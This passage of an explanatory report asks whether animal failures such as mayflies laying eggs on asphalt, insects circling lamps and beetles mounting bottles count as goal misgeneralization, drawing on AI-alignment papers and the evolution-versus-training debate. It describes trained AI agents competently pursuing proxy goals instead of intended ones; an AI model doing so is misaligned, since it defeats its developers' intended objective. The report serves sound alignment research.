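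The simulation shows that the reflex is enough to produce the behaviour, but another process might too. The researchers therefore tested the main rival explanation, that insects use the lamp as a compass. An insect doing this should keep the lamp on the same side of its body. While wild insects circled one lamp, the researchers switched it off and lit another. In 25 of the 37 recordings in which an insect began to circle the new lamp, it reversed direction, which put the lamp on its other side.

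Fabian and colleagues' account leaves some questions open. Three oleander hawkmoths flew over the laboratory lamps undisturbed, although lights in the field do trap hawkmoths. The researchers also don't know why insects don't tilt toward the moon. Their account covers what insects do close to a lamp but not how they get there. In an experiment they cite, only 2 of 50 moths released 85 metres from a light ended their flight at it, which suggests that lamps mostly catch insects that are already passing.

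Light may also attract moths to some degree. Jägerbrand, Andersson and Nilsson Tengelin (2023), in *Dose–effects in behavioural responses of moths to light*, put wax moths one at a time into a dark box with a lamp at one end. In 96 trials they saw no moth fly directly to the light, but the moths walked on the lamp more often when it was brighter. A reflex that controls posture in flight doesn't obviously explain the walking.

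The case that insects circle, stall and crash without planning is still strong. The harm to them is less certain, because Fabian and colleagues measured flight paths and not survival or offspring. An insect that crashes or circles all night presumably loses time, energy and sometimes its life.

### Mayflies that lay their eggs on roads

The mayflies near Budapest are a much better example of a harmful failure. One female's packet holds 6,000 to 9,000 eggs, and adults live so briefly that a female that lays on a road has usually lost her only chance to reproduce.

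Kriska and colleagues identified the cue by laying sheets of different materials on the road and counting the mayflies that landed on a ten-centimetre square of each in 30 seconds. In 14 such counts of one species on an evening in May 1996, 530 mayflies landed on shiny black plastic, 10 on shiny white plastic and 4 on aluminium foil. All three surfaces were shiny, so shine alone did not attract them. In five counts of a second species the following year, 241 landed on the black plastic and one on matt black cloth, so darkness alone did not attract them either. Of all these materials, only the shiny black plastic strongly polarizes light as water does. Heat does not explain the difference, because the test surfaces were equally warm.

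*Lamp-Lit Bridges as Dual Light-Traps for the Night-Swarming Mayfly, Ephoron virgo* (Szaz, Horvath and colleagues, 2015) describes a species whose females fly upstream along the Danube before laying, which makes up for the distance their eggs and larvae drift downstream. They fly above the river's polarized reflection, which breaks off at a bridge north of Budapest. Many flew up to the bridge lamps and eventually laid their eggs on the road below, where 99 percent of the bodies were female. *Method to improve the survival of night-swarming mayflies near bridges* lists reports of similar swarms on the Mississippi, the Rhine and the Ebro.

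Szaz and colleagues placed polarized and unpolarized lamps of equal intensity above the river to separate the effects of the two kinds of light. They counted about 150,000 mayflies in 1,500 photographs taken over four evenings. The polarized lamp attracted on average five to ten times as many as the unpolarized one.

Szaz and colleagues describe the females as flying directly to the bridge lamps, which does not fit well with what Fabian and colleagues found in other insects. Mayflies may steer toward lamps, or the difference may come from judging flight paths by eye and from ordinary video. This uncertainty about how the females reach the bridge does not affect the evidence that polarized light makes them lay eggs there.

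These experiments establish which cue the mayflies follow, but not what happens inside them. A planner that wanted to reach water and mistook asphalt for water would also lay on the road. The best evidence against this explanation is that the females touch the dry road several times just before laying, yet lay anyway. An animal that was checking for water should have noticed, unless it cannot feel the difference or doesn't use what it feels. A rule that links polarized light to egg-laying is simpler because it explains the behavior without either assumption, but nobody has traced the rule through the mayfly's nervous system or tested it as thoroughly as Fabian and colleagues tested theirs.

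An animal that lays its eggs in a harmful place may not be following such a simple rule. Hale and colleagues let midges, small flies that breed in water, choose among dishes of different saltiness. The females partly avoided the saltiest water but still laid some eggs there, and fewer of those eggs hatched. The midges could be weighing several cues badly, or they could have a single weak aversion to salt.

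### Turtle hatchlings that crawl inland

Sea turtles usually hatch at night. The hatchlings crawl toward the brighter, lower part of the horizon and away from tall dark shapes. On a natural beach this takes them to the sea, because the horizon is lower and brighter over the water than over the dunes and trees. On a developed beach, the brightest light may come from a street or a hotel, and the hatchlings go inland, where they dry out, meet predators or get run over. WGBH, a Boston public broadcaster, reports that hotel lights can also send mother turtles the wrong way after they lay their eggs.

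In 1968 the psychologists Nicholas Mrosovsky and Sara Shettleworth covered one eye of green turtle hatchlings, and the hatchlings circled toward the side of the open eye. They would do this if they followed a simple rule of turning toward whichever eye receives more light. A hatchling following that rule would normally end up facing the brightest direction, but with one eye covered it would never stop turning. A planner that knew where the sea was would have no reason to circle, although one with badly distorted vision might.

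Michael Salmon and colleagues found in 1992 that sea turtle hatchlings in laboratory arenas avoid tall silhouettes, so they respond to the shape of the horizon as well as to brightness. Salmon and Blair Witherington later found that artificial lights disrupt hatchlings less under a bright moon, presumably because the lights then stand out less against the sky.

Hatchlings make this crawl once, within minutes of reaching the surface, so they cannot have learned from earlier trips that light leads to water. This rules out a learned plan. It does not strictly rule out an inborn expectation about the sea, but the circling suggests that hatchlings steer largely by balancing the light in their two eyes. The harm is obvious when a hatchling dies on a road, but surveyors usually measure it from tracks in the sand the next morning, which are better evidence of where the hatchlings went than of how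 many died.

### Gull chicks, geese and exaggerated cues

A herring gull has a yellow bill with a red patch near the tip. Its chicks peck at the bill, and the parent brings up food. In experiments published in 1950, Niko Tinbergen and A. C. Perdeck showed chicks models of a gull's head and counted the pecks. A thin red rod with three white bands, which looked very little like a gull, got about a quarter more pecks than a realistic model of the head.

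The red rod is a *supernormal stimulus*, an artificial object that provokes a stronger response than the natural one because it exaggerates the features that trigger the response. Supernormal stimuli are easy to confuse with ordinary mistakes. Let R(x) be the strength of an animal's response to an object x, and suppose that the animal acts when R(x) is above some threshold θ. It mistakes an artificial object *a* for a natural object *n* when

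R(a) > θ.

The artificial object is supernormal only when

R(a) > R(n).

An animal can mistakenly respond to a substitute even if it would prefer the real thing. To show that a stimulus is supernormal, an experimenter has to compare the animal's responses to that stimulus and to the real thing.

Natural selection can leave an animal open to supernormal stimuli because it shapes responses only to objects that the animal's ancestors met. If bigger eggs were usually healthier, a bird that preferred the biggest egg in sight would do well. Nothing would have stopped that preference from extending to eggs too big for any bird to lay.

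In 2009 the Dutch biologist Carel ten Cate re-examined Tinbergen's early tests of patch colour on gull chicks and found that a black patch had got more pecks than a red one. Tinbergen had compared every other model with the red-patched one, so the chicks saw that one most often and probably tired of it. He noticed the problem and adjusted the figures using a small extra test, but later presented them without explaining the adjustment. Ten Cate and colleagues repeated the work and confirmed that Tinbergen had been right about both the flaw and the preference for red.

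The second correction is that the peck is partly learned. The American biologist Jack Hailman studied laughing gulls in the 1960s and found that chicks peck more accurately as they get older and, with experience of being fed, become choosier about which heads they peck. Like a habit, the peck can be learned without being planned. Nobody tested these chicks by devaluing the food, and a chick loses almost nothing by pecking at a piece of cardboard.

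The greylag goose provides better evidence about planning, at least for one movement. When an egg lies outside the nest, the goose stretches out her neck, puts her bill behind the egg and rolls it back. Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen reported in 1938 that if someone takes the egg away after she starts, she may keep pulling her bill toward the nest with nothing under it. The small sideways movements that steady the egg stop, so they depend on the feel of the egg, but the pull, once started, can continue to its end without the egg.

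The goose is less machine-like than popular accounts often suggest. In 1968 the biologist George Barlow proposed replacing "fixed action pattern", the usual term for such behaviour, with "modal action pattern", because even stereotyped movements vary from one performance to the next. We also learn little from the empty pull about why the goose starts. She could in principle decide to fetch the egg and then carry out a movement she does not monitor closely, as a person may swing at a ball that has already changed course.

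Geese will also try to retrieve objects that are not eggs, and many retellings add that they prefer giant ones. More careful evidence for such a preference comes from herring gulls. Gerard Baerends and colleagues put pairs of dummy eggs on the rims of gulls' nests and recorded which egg the gull rolled in first. After correcting for the gulls' tendency to favour one side of the nest, they found that the gulls preferred eggs larger than their own.

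By this standard, it is unclear whether asphalt is supernormal for mayflies. Szaz and colleagues call it a supernormal cue, but they compared polarized with unpolarized lamps and did not let the mayflies choose between a road and an equally accessible stretch of river. Horváth, Bernáth and Molnár reported a more direct comparison for other insects in *Dragonflies find crude oil visually more attractive than water* (1998).

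### Beetles on beer bottles

The jewel beetle may be the best-known evolutionary trap, but it is the weakest case here. In September 1981, the biologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz found male beetles trying to mate with discarded beer bottles near Dongara in Western Australia. The bottles were short, brown and shiny, with small bumps near the base. Female beetles are large, brown and dimpled, and they cannot fly, so males search for them from the air.

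Gwynne and Rentz set out four bottles on open ground. Two of the bottles attracted beetles within 30 minutes, and the researchers saw a total of six males mount the bottles. The males did not leave until someone removed them, and one stayed while ants bit its genitals. According to Scientific American's *IgNobel Prize WINNER*, wine bottles of a different shade of brown attracted none. Gwynne and Rentz published this in 1983 as a two-page note, which won an Ig Nobel Prize in 2011.

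The note shows that males mount bottles, but not which feature of the bottle attracts them. A wine bottle differs from a beer bottle in shape as well as colour. *Fluoro orange the new red light symbol for randy beetles* (Mitchell, 2016) reports that park rangers later saw dozens of males trying to mate with fluorescent orange safety equipment. Safety vests have no glass bumps, so the bumps may not be necessary. *This beetle's misplaced affection has deadly consequences* (Van Den Berg, 2021) reports that biologists still debate which member of the genus Gwynne and Rentz saw.

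Gwynne and Rentz suggested that the bottle was a supernormal stimulus, but they did not offer males a choice between a bottle and a female. The males may simply have accepted anything large, brown and shiny. Most writers who retell the story present the suggestion as fact.

There is even less evidence that bottles endanger the species. *The Giant Jewel Beetle That Mates With Beer Bottles* states that the habit seriously threatens the beetle's survival, and WGBH reports that brewers removed the bumps after learning that their bottles were affecting the population. Neither gives a count of beetles before or after. Scientific American reported that nobody had yet studied the effect on the population, and Mitchell reported that the habit was not considered a threat to survival, because most of the bush has no bottles in it. A parks manager told Mitchell that the story about the brewery was a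 rumour. According to Crew in *Australia's beer-loving jewel beetle*, Gwynne and Rentz warned only that discarded bottles could interfere with mating.

The evidence about planning is equally weak. A male that ignores biting ants doesn't seem to be weighing consequences, but observations of six males on one occasion can't establish how males normally choose a mate or whether they would eventually give up. The note reports only one death, a male found covered in ants about an inch from a bottle, and nobody saw how it died.

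### How strong is each case?

Few cases have both strong evidence against planning and a large measured loss. The bacteria have the best-understood mechanism, but the mayflies have the clearest loss.

| Case | Misleading cue | Evidence of cost | Evidence against planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* and indigestible sugars | Molecules that bind to a receptor | None measured | Very strong: biochemists have traced the pathway from receptor to motor |
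| Insects at lamps | Brightest direction taken as up | Crashes and trapped flight, but no count of lost offspring | Strong: a simple reflex reproduces the flight paths, and tests count against a compass |
| Mayflies on asphalt | Horizontally polarized light | All eggs laid on the road die | Moderate to strong: experiments isolate the cue, and females lay after touching dry ground |
| Turtle hatchlings and artificial light | Bright, low horizon | Deaths inland, though surveys often record only tracks | Moderate to strong: hatchlings have no experience, and covering one eye makes them circle |
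| Greylag geese and missing eggs | Egg-like object outside the nest | A few wasted seconds | Moderate for the pull, weak for the decision to start it |
| Gull chicks and painted rods | Red colour and contrast on a thin shape | Almost none | Moderate: very young chicks respond to crude models, but nobody devalued the food |
| Jewel beetles on bottles | Probably colour and shine | One dead male near a bottle; no population data | Weak: a short field note on a few males |

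## Do these failures count as goal misgeneralization?

Mayflies on asphalt and moths at lamps come to harm, but that alone doesn't show whether they are misgeneralizing a goal or have lost their abilities. The two 2022 papers that introduced goal misgeneralization each contain a test for distinguishing these failures in trained programs, and one can try both tests on animals.

### Goal-seeker or device?

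Langosco and colleagues take their test from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018). An observer records a system's path and works out which of two descriptions predicts it better: an *agent* that chooses moves that bring it nearer to some goal, or a *device* that follows a fixed rule linking what it senses to what it does.

The observer doesn't know in advance which goal or which rule to consider, so the calculation covers many of each. Let τ be the observed path, R a possible goal written as a reward function, and d a possible device. The weights η express how plausible the observer found each goal or device beforehand. Then

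p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) η_dev(d)

The upper formula takes the probability of the path if the system were pursuing a given goal, and averages it over all the goals. The lower formula does the same for devices. A policy (a system's way of choosing actions) undergoes goal misgeneralization if, in the new environment, it earns little reward and p_agt(τ) is on average larger than p_dev(τ).

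Langosco and colleagues checked the formulas on a 20-by-20 grid, using paths they constructed themselves instead of training anything. For goal misgeneralization, they moved the goal and used the shortest path to its old location. For capability failure, they used a path that moved at random for 50 steps unless it crossed a memorized route, which it then followed. The scores are negative log-likelihoods, so a lower number means a better prediction.

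| Path | Agent description | Device description | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal where it was in training | 5.7 | 20.8 | 99.99% |
| Goal misgeneralization | 14.1 | 30 | 99.99% |
| Capability failure | 72 | 69 | 7% |
| Success with the goal anywhere | 10.5 | 30.5 | 99.99% |

The gap between 14.1 and 30 means that the misgeneralizing path is roughly eight million times as probable under the agent description as under the device description. Neither predicts the wandering path well, but the device description does slightly better.

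This test can classify a system as an agent even if it does no internal search. A table that stored one move for each square would produce the same shortest paths without comparing anything. The test still wouldn't classify the table as a device, because the devices in this test sense only the kind of square ahead and can't respond to their position. Even if they could, an observer who didn't know the table's contents would have a one-in-four chance of guessing the move at each new square, while an observer who had guessed the goal could predict one move after another. The table would count as an agent because that description summarizes its behaviour better, whatever produces it.

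Orseau and colleagues give the real example of AlphaGo's policy network, which plays Go at a high level even without looking ahead. A mechanical description would be a long list of seemingly arbitrary numbers, but "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a great deal. A thermostat is a borderline case because "heat when the temperature is below the setting" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple.

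Their experiments also show what makes a system look like a device. They moved a marker around a grid that contained four coloured balloons, and the only goals they considered were reaching one of the balloons. When the marker went straight to a balloon, the agent description scored 11.31 and the device description 18.16, where lower is better. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the device description scored 18.01 and the agent description 37.48. The device description also did better when the marker followed the walls, scoring 20.09 against 45.55. A rule to turn whenever a wall is ahead covers everything the wall-follower does, though one could also say that it wants to avoid walls.

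### Could it still have done the right thing?

Shah and colleagues wanted a definition that applies to any learning system, including those without a reward function. They chose examples that meet three conditions:

- The system behaves well in training and badly in the new setting, without further training in between.
- It visibly keeps clear capabilities in the new setting.
- An observer can attribute a goal to it there, because it scores close to the best possible on some non-trivial task.

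Unlike Langosco and colleagues' definition, Shah and colleagues' also requires that the system still be capable of the intended task in the new setting. If it isn't, Shah and colleagues call the result a capability failure, however purposeful the behaviour looks.

They provisionally define a system as capable of a task if its developers could tune it to do the task well in little time compared with training it from scratch. In one of their toy examples, an assistant scores flights by their cost, their number of stops and whether they fly at night. The assistant is capable of choosing the most expensive flight, because changing the weights on these features could make it do so. It is not capable of choosing the option with the fewest daytime flights, because it has no feature for them and no change to the weights would make up for that.

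Nobody can quickly retune an adult beetle, so a reasonable substitute is to check whether the animal can still do the intended task in the same surroundings when it meets the real target instead of the misleading cue.

### A beetle, a moth and a ring of ants

The male jewel beetles that mounted beer bottles look like a candidate for goal misgeneralization. Time spent on a bottle produces no offspring, so the behaviour is bad for fitness. The males keep their capabilities, since they still fly, spot an object from the air, land on it and hold on. An observer can attribute to them the goal of mounting large, brown, shiny objects, and the six males in the field note did this about as well as possible, since they all stayed on their bottles until someone pulled them off. They could presumably have mated with a female if they had found one there.

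The agents-and-devices test is harder to apply because it needs detailed flight paths, which a short field note can hardly supply. Even with good records, the result would depend on which devices the observer considered. A device such as "fly toward anything brown and shiny" would predict a straight approach to a bottle just as well as the goal would.

Which goal to attribute to an animal is also unclear. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) calls this the problem of granularity. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may be after that piece, any cheese, or just relief from hunger, and one run doesn't show which. The beetles pose the same problem. Rangers later saw males on fluorescent orange safety gear, which is hard to reconcile with a goal of mounting brown things. The mayflies are the better example because they satisfy Shah and colleagues' conditions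 in the same way as the beetles, and experiments have identified their cue.

An insect circling a lamp looks more like a capability failure than goal misgeneralization. Near the lamp it can't reliably fly level, an ability it would need for anything else it might do. It isn't seeking the lamp either, since it mostly flies at right angles to the lamp's direction. Its path also resembles that of the circling marker that Orseau and colleagues' test classified as a device.

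Shah and colleagues would require the insect to be capable of the intended task in the new setting, and an insect that stalls or flips over beside a lamp is not capable of normal flight there. One could object that the insect does have a goal, to keep its back toward the brightest light, and that it achieves this goal. That description fits the reflex that controls posture, and a test that included this goal might well come out differently, but the insect as a whole still isn't using its flying skills to pursue it.

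Army ants follow the scent trail left by the ants ahead of them. If a group loses the main column, its trail can close into a loop, and the ants may march around it in a "death spiral" until they die. A commenter on Barnett's lander proposal raised this as a borderline case, because a colony exploring for food carries out a kind of search spread over many ants, whether or not any single ant searches.

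Each ant in the ring follows the trail, as it would on a successful raid, but the trail no longer leads anywhere, so no ant needs to have a wrong goal. The colony can no longer find food or get home, and the circling doesn't competently serve any other purpose. Even if we call the scent a proxy that each ant pursues, the failure is one of capability on Shah and colleagues' definition, because a stranded ant with no other trail to follow probably couldn't get home anyway.

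The agents-and-devices test can't settle whether these failures count as goal misgeneralization. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that systems of several agents don't fit naturally into it. Rajcic and Søgaard use two mice competing for cheese to show how interaction complicates a related method. Each mouse's best move depends on the other's, so an observer has to model each mouse's model of the other, and the calculation quickly becomes intractable. A similar problem arises with ants even if they don't reason about one another. What an ant in the ring does depends mostly on the ants in front of it, so a method that treats those ants as a fixed part of the environment leaves out the cause of the failure.

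### Can a reflex have a goal?

The beetle's and the mayfly's failures count as goal misgeneralization only if a reflex can have a goal. If a reflex is only a mechanism, these animals have no goal to misgeneralize. But if behaviour alone is enough to ascribe a goal, almost everything has one, and the occurrence thesis is nearly true by definition.

Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, support the view that a reflex is a mere device. They describe goals as representations that combine with knowledge about the world to guide behaviour. For example, a runner who wants to avoid injury starts to stretch after learning that stretching helps. Abel and Ho cite devaluation experiments as a way to detect such goals. By this standard, a mayfly that reflexively lays eggs over polarized light has no goal, although Abel and Ho do not present their account as a strict definition.

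*Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) also sets a standard for agency that a reflex doesn't meet. It defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. If someone changed a heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch the heater on when the room was cold, so the thermostat isn't an agent under this definition. Its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the change, so the thermostat and its design process together are an agent.

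Kenton and colleagues point out that a policy learned by reinforcement learning generally isn't an agent by this standard either, because it is frozen after training and can't adapt. Langosco and colleagues demonstrated goal misgeneralization in such policies, so anyone who rejects the mayfly for this reason has to reject the original machine examples too. Kenton and Kumar evidently didn't intend that, since they also helped write *Goal Misgeneralization* in the same year, and *Goal Misgeneralization* uses a much looser sense of "goal".

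Ascribing goals from behaviour alone has the opposite problem. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) proved in *Formalising the intentional stance 1* that an observer can interpret any system as acting optimally toward some goal, given some beliefs, although the interpretation may be trivial. Because the observer chooses both the goal and the beliefs, more than one description fits the mayfly, as with Barnett's lander. The mayfly may want water and mistake the road for it, or it may want polarized light.

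Shah and colleagues accept examples of goal misgeneralization in which "goal" means very little. One is an image classifier that was supposed to recognize wolves but responded to snow, because every wolf in its training pictures stood in snow. Another classifier was more likely to call a skin lesion malignant if the photograph contained a ruler. Few people would suggest that such classifiers plan anything, so if detecting snow is a goal, the occurrence thesis doesn't need evidence from insects, but it also becomes much less interesting.

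### The intentional-stance reply

The usual way out of the dilemma is Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, an idea he introduced in *Intentional Systems* (1971). To take this stance toward something is to predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. His *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988) counts anything predictable in this way as an intentional system, "whatever its innards". On this view, a reflex can have a behavioural goal, and no other kind of goal is required.

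This doesn't give everything a goal. As *AI Wellbeing* (2025) explains, Dennett requires that talk of beliefs and desires explain a system better than treating it as a physical object or an artifact. A falling stone doesn't qualify, because even if we say it wants to reach the ground, we still need physics to explain why its path is a parabola.

Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, suggests a stricter condition, that we should attribute a goal only when it unifies behaviours that no single mechanism explains. An animal may seek food in many ways, triggered by different sights and smells, and the goal of getting food shows what these behaviours have in common. A thermostat has one mechanism, so attributing a goal to it adds nothing. The simplest reflexes would fail Bennett's condition for the same reason. If one rule linking polarized light to egg-laying explains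 all of a mayfly's relevant behaviour, a goal isn't needed to explain it.

Usefulness also comes in degrees. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) quantifies Dennett's idea as how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random. In its example, a mouse has cheese on its left or its right. A mouse that moves at random scores 0, one that goes toward the cheese 80 percent of the time scores 0.19, and one that always does scores 0.69. A mouse that plans and a mouse that acts by reflex get the same score if they make the same choices.

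A single choice between two options can never score more than 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, so a record of whether a mayfly laid her eggs on a road is weak evidence of a goal. A long approach with many turns, from several starting points, would provide much more evidence. Kenton and colleagues similarly object that the agents-and-devices test can't work well when a system has only a few possible behaviours. They also object that the test considers only what a system actually does, so a rock that happens to fit a pipe could pass for an agent that wants to block it. Varying the width of the pipe would reveal the difference, because the rock would stay the same size in a wider pipe.

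Rajcic and Søgaard are less optimistic, arguing that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively because any measure only shows how well a chosen model fits the system. This matters less for the occurrence thesis than it may seem, because researchers can check how well the model fits in situations they didn't use to choose it.

In the comments on Barnett's first post, Vlad Mikulik, the co-author of the 2019 paper who was happy to stop describing learned agents as optimizers, still wanted to talk about their goals. Mikulik thought that "optimizer", unlike "goal", assumes too much theory, and that researchers should keep thinking in terms of goals while they work out what goals are. Barnett's alternative, "malign generalization", doesn't mention goals, so it loses the idea that a system can competently pursue something other than what it was selected for. This idea requires only a distinction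 between a system's goal and the criterion it was selected by, which even the intentional stance allows.

Elsewhere Mikulik identified a weakness in attributing goals from behaviour alone. If a system contains an evaluation of some outcome and uses it to decide, we can predict that describing it by that goal will fail where the evaluation stops guiding the rest of the system. If a system only looks as though it is pursuing an outcome, we don't know why the description works or when it will fail. Knowing an animal's reflex can fill this gap. A biologist who knows that mayflies respond to polarized light can predict their behaviour over a surface they have never encountered, even if the word "goal" adds nothing to the prediction.

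### What the thesis still claims

The occurrence thesis would be trivial if every system without internal search automatically passed the tests, but the insect at the lamp and the randomly wandering path do not. Ascribing a goal is informative only if the observer chooses the goal first, then checks whether it predicts behaviour better than its rivals in a situation where their predictions differ.

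The mayflies pass this check. We can predict which of the test sheets near Budapest they landed on if we assume their goal was to find surfaces that polarize light as water does. If we assume their goal was to reach water, we must add that they believed shiny black plastic was water, and that belief would have to depend on polarized light too. If the mayflies had lost their abilities, they should have landed more or less anywhere.

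*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes a similar check on trained agents. To tell whether an agent with a low score was pursuing the wrong goal, the researchers also measured how well it did at the proxy, which they had never used as a reward. In a version of Barnett's game with keys and chests, the agent could reach at most three chests in the relevant mazes, so carrying more than three keys suggested that it was collecting keys for their own sake. An agent that did badly at both the task and the proxy would have looked incapable instead.

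One can also state the thesis without the word "goal": a system that performs no internal search can keep its skills in a new situation and reliably direct them at a proxy, to the detriment of the training objective. Abel and Ho could accept this and object only to the name. Whether it is true depends on what happens inside the system and on how the system behaves when the proxy and the training objective require different actions, both of which could have been different.

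The name "goal misgeneralization" still matters, because "goal" implies abilities that a reflex lacks. People expect someone with a goal to use new information, find another way when the usual one is blocked, and perhaps resist interference. The mayfly's behaviour on asphalt gives no reason to expect any of this. If someone covered the road with matt cloth, a mayfly acting on reflex could not work out where the polarized light had gone or how to get it back.

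## Is natural selection enough like training for the comparison to hold?

A mayfly that lays her eggs on a road shows what natural selection can produce. She is evidence about machine learning only if selection and training share the features that cause the failure. The comparison has four parts, shown here for both the mayfly and Barnett's imaginary lander.

| In machine learning | The lander | The mayfly |
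|---|---|---|
| Training process | Reinforcement learning | Natural selection over many generations |
| Training objective | Reward for landing between the flags | Fitness |
| Learned policy | Rules for steering to red ground | An inherited reflex to lay eggs over polarized light |
| Distribution shift | Blue pads and a red crater | An asphalt road beside a creek |

Natural selection and training work very differently. Most neural networks learn by gradient descent, in which an algorithm calculates how a small change to each internal number would affect the score and then adjusts them all to improve it. Natural selection involves no such calculation. Genes mutate at random, and some variants leave more copies than others. The difference affects how fast each process works and probably which rules it finds first, but situations that never arise can't influence either one. A mayfly gained nothing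 by telling asphalt from water before there were roads, and the lander gains nothing by looking for flags while every pad is red.

Another difference is that developers usually stop training a network before they use it, whereas selection never stops. Mayflies that avoid roads leave more descendants, so roads are now part of the environment that shapes the species. Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization allows no further training between the old setting and the new one. A population observed over many generations does not meet this condition, but a single female mayfly does, because selection cannot change her genes between the creek and the road. A trained network is therefore comparable to an individual animal rather than to a species.

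### Does selection have a target?

Kaj Sotala argues in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* that selection favours particular traits, and that fitness only measures how strongly it favours them and is not what selection optimizes.

Sotala's example is a breeder who likes light-coloured moths. Suppose that one gene controls colour and has a light variant and a dark variant. Of 100 moths, 36 carry two light copies, 48 carry one of each and 16 carry two dark copies. The breeder lets all of the first group breed, three quarters of the second and half of the third. If each chosen moth contributes 100 copies to the next generation, the light variant goes from 120 copies to 5,400 and the dark one from 80 to 2,600. Their fitnesses are the ratios, 45 and 32.5. If *p* is the light variant's share of all copies, and *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the two fitnesses, its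 share in the next generation is

p′ = p·w₁ / (p·w₁ + (1 − p)·w₂)

which here takes it from 60 percent to 67.5 percent. The breeder was selecting for lightness, and it would be odd to say that the breeder was selecting for fitness. The arithmetic stays the same if birds do the selecting by eating the moths they can see.

*Concepts of fitness and selection* supports this reading of the term. It examines four definitions of fitness and argues that each can be understood as a measure of the intensity of selection. This would explain why biologists can state the basic theory of evolution without mentioning fitness.

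Sotala adds that the traits selection favours keep changing. Soot from factories made dark moths harder for birds to see, so selection favoured dark colouring until cleaner air reversed the advantage. Some bacteria make a toxin together with an antidote, which helps them while their neighbours have no defence. Once only immune bacteria are left, making the toxin wastes energy and selection removes it. The antidote is then useless and disappears too, after which the toxin is useful again. Selection can also lower a population's average fitness. A bush that grows a trunk can shade its neighbours and take their water, but when every plant has a trunk, they all shade one another and produce less fruit than the bushes did.

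People who train a network to classify pictures, by contrast, use the same criterion throughout. Sotala concludes that a trained system should be more likely than an evolved one to keep doing what it was selected for.

A commenter accepted nearly all of this biology but still thought the comparison reasonable, because the traits that selection favours are "not drawn from a hat". Dark moths became more common because they were better at surviving birds. A breeder can pick a colour arbitrarily and breed moths of that colour, but in nature the environment determines which colour helps a moth to reproduce. It therefore makes more sense to say that selection favours survival and reproduction than that it favours any colour. The commenter also pointed out that training can favour different behaviour at different times. A Go program that learns by playing other versions of itself may be rewarded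 for a tactic only until its opponents learn the defence.

Sotala replied that the Go program always gets rewarded for winning, whereas the bacteria are like a program that gets rewarded for winning, then for losing, then for winning again. This comparison seems wrong. Making a toxin corresponds to a tactic, and winning corresponds to leaving more descendants than rivals do, which selection favors at every stage of the cycle. A program that learned rock-paper-scissors by playing copies of itself could go through a similar cycle even though its reward never changed.

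The claim that fitness only measures the strength of selection also has a parallel in reinforcement learning, as another commenter noted. In a simple algorithm called REINFORCE, each step of learning changes the network's internal numbers θ by

Δθ = α · G · ∇ log π(a | s)

where π(a | s) is the probability that the network gives to action *a* in situation *s*, α is a fixed step size and G is the reward that followed. The last term points in the direction that makes the chosen action more likely, and G determines how far the numbers move in that direction. Reward therefore measures the strength of an update much as fitness measures the strength of selection. If this is a reason to deny that selection has a target, it is also a reason to deny that this kind of training has one.

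Sotala does not discuss reflexive animals, but the objection applies to them at least as well as to people. One can say that selection favoured laying eggs on surfaces that polarize light, so a mayfly that lays her eggs on a road has not misgeneralized. One could say the same of the lander, since training reinforced steering toward red ground. But both descriptions leave out why selection or training favoured the behaviour. Selection would have removed the reflex if eggs laid on such surfaces had always died, and the lander would not have learned to steer toward red ground if that ground had never lain between flags.

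The objection still has some force. A developer writes down a reward function before training starts, and anyone can read it, but nobody wrote down fitness. A biologist who counts hatched eggs is choosing a standard by which to judge the mayfly. That standard is reasonable because it explains why the mayfly has the reflex, but calling it her training objective is an analogy.

Sotala later separated two versions of the argument from evolution. The weaker version is that a behaviour, once a process has created it, continues even when its consequences change, so training a system to pursue something in one setting gives no particular reason to expect it to pursue the same thing in a very different one. Sotala agrees with this version, but not with the stronger one, which is that we should expect the system to depart so far from its original goal that its behaviour becomes practically unrecognizable.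 *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, a defence of the comparison, similarly treats it as uncontroversial that people regularly trade fitness against other things they value, and as more controversial that an AI which valued goodness only the way people value fitness would produce a poor future. The occurrence thesis needs only the weaker version, so Sotala's objection to the stronger one, even if correct, does not refute it.

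### Lifetime learning

Quintin Pope (2022), in *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI*, argues that evolution shaped human values only indirectly, through genes that specify how a brain learns and what it finds rewarding. Each person's values then came from learning during their lifetime. Evolution therefore involves two nested levels of optimization, while gradient descent has only one, because it directly adjusts the network that produces the AI's behavior. Pope thinks a person learning from experience is a better comparison for training an AI.

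Pope gives several other reasons. A genome has far fewer adjustable parts than a brain or a large network. Researchers can observe billions of people learning and can experiment on them, but humans evolved only once, under conditions that nobody knows in detail. Evolution also could not have made people value genetic fitness itself. Selection acts only on differences between individuals, and no ancestral human could have valued fitness more than others did, because none had the concept.

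Pope roughly estimated that 60 percent of the evidence on how a system's values relate to its training should come from human learning and 4 percent from human evolution. A later note on the post shifted much of the weight to results from machine learning. Pope does not claim that people always pursue what rewards them. Most people would refuse to press a button that gave them the greatest possible pleasure but killed a family member, because of values they had learned earlier.

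A commenter on Pope's post raised a separate problem for the comparison with human learning by asking what the outer target of human learning is. A machine's reward function is written down, but neuroscientists are still working out what the brain's reward system responds to.

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Pope also argues that each person's brain learns afresh from the world it grows up in, so ancient and modern humans resemble two networks trained on different data rather than one network moved to a new environment. The differences between them therefore do not show how a trained network behaves when its surroundings change.

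These objections are much weaker for an animal that acts on an inherited reflex. (Pope writes only about people, so the extension to animals is this report's.) A turtle hatchling's crawl toward the light is unlearned. Selection acted on the crawl itself, because hatchlings that crawled the wrong way died. On a beach lit by street lamps, a hatchling applies the same inherited rule in a new setting rather than learning a new rule from the lamps. Pope says the human case lacks this kind of change.

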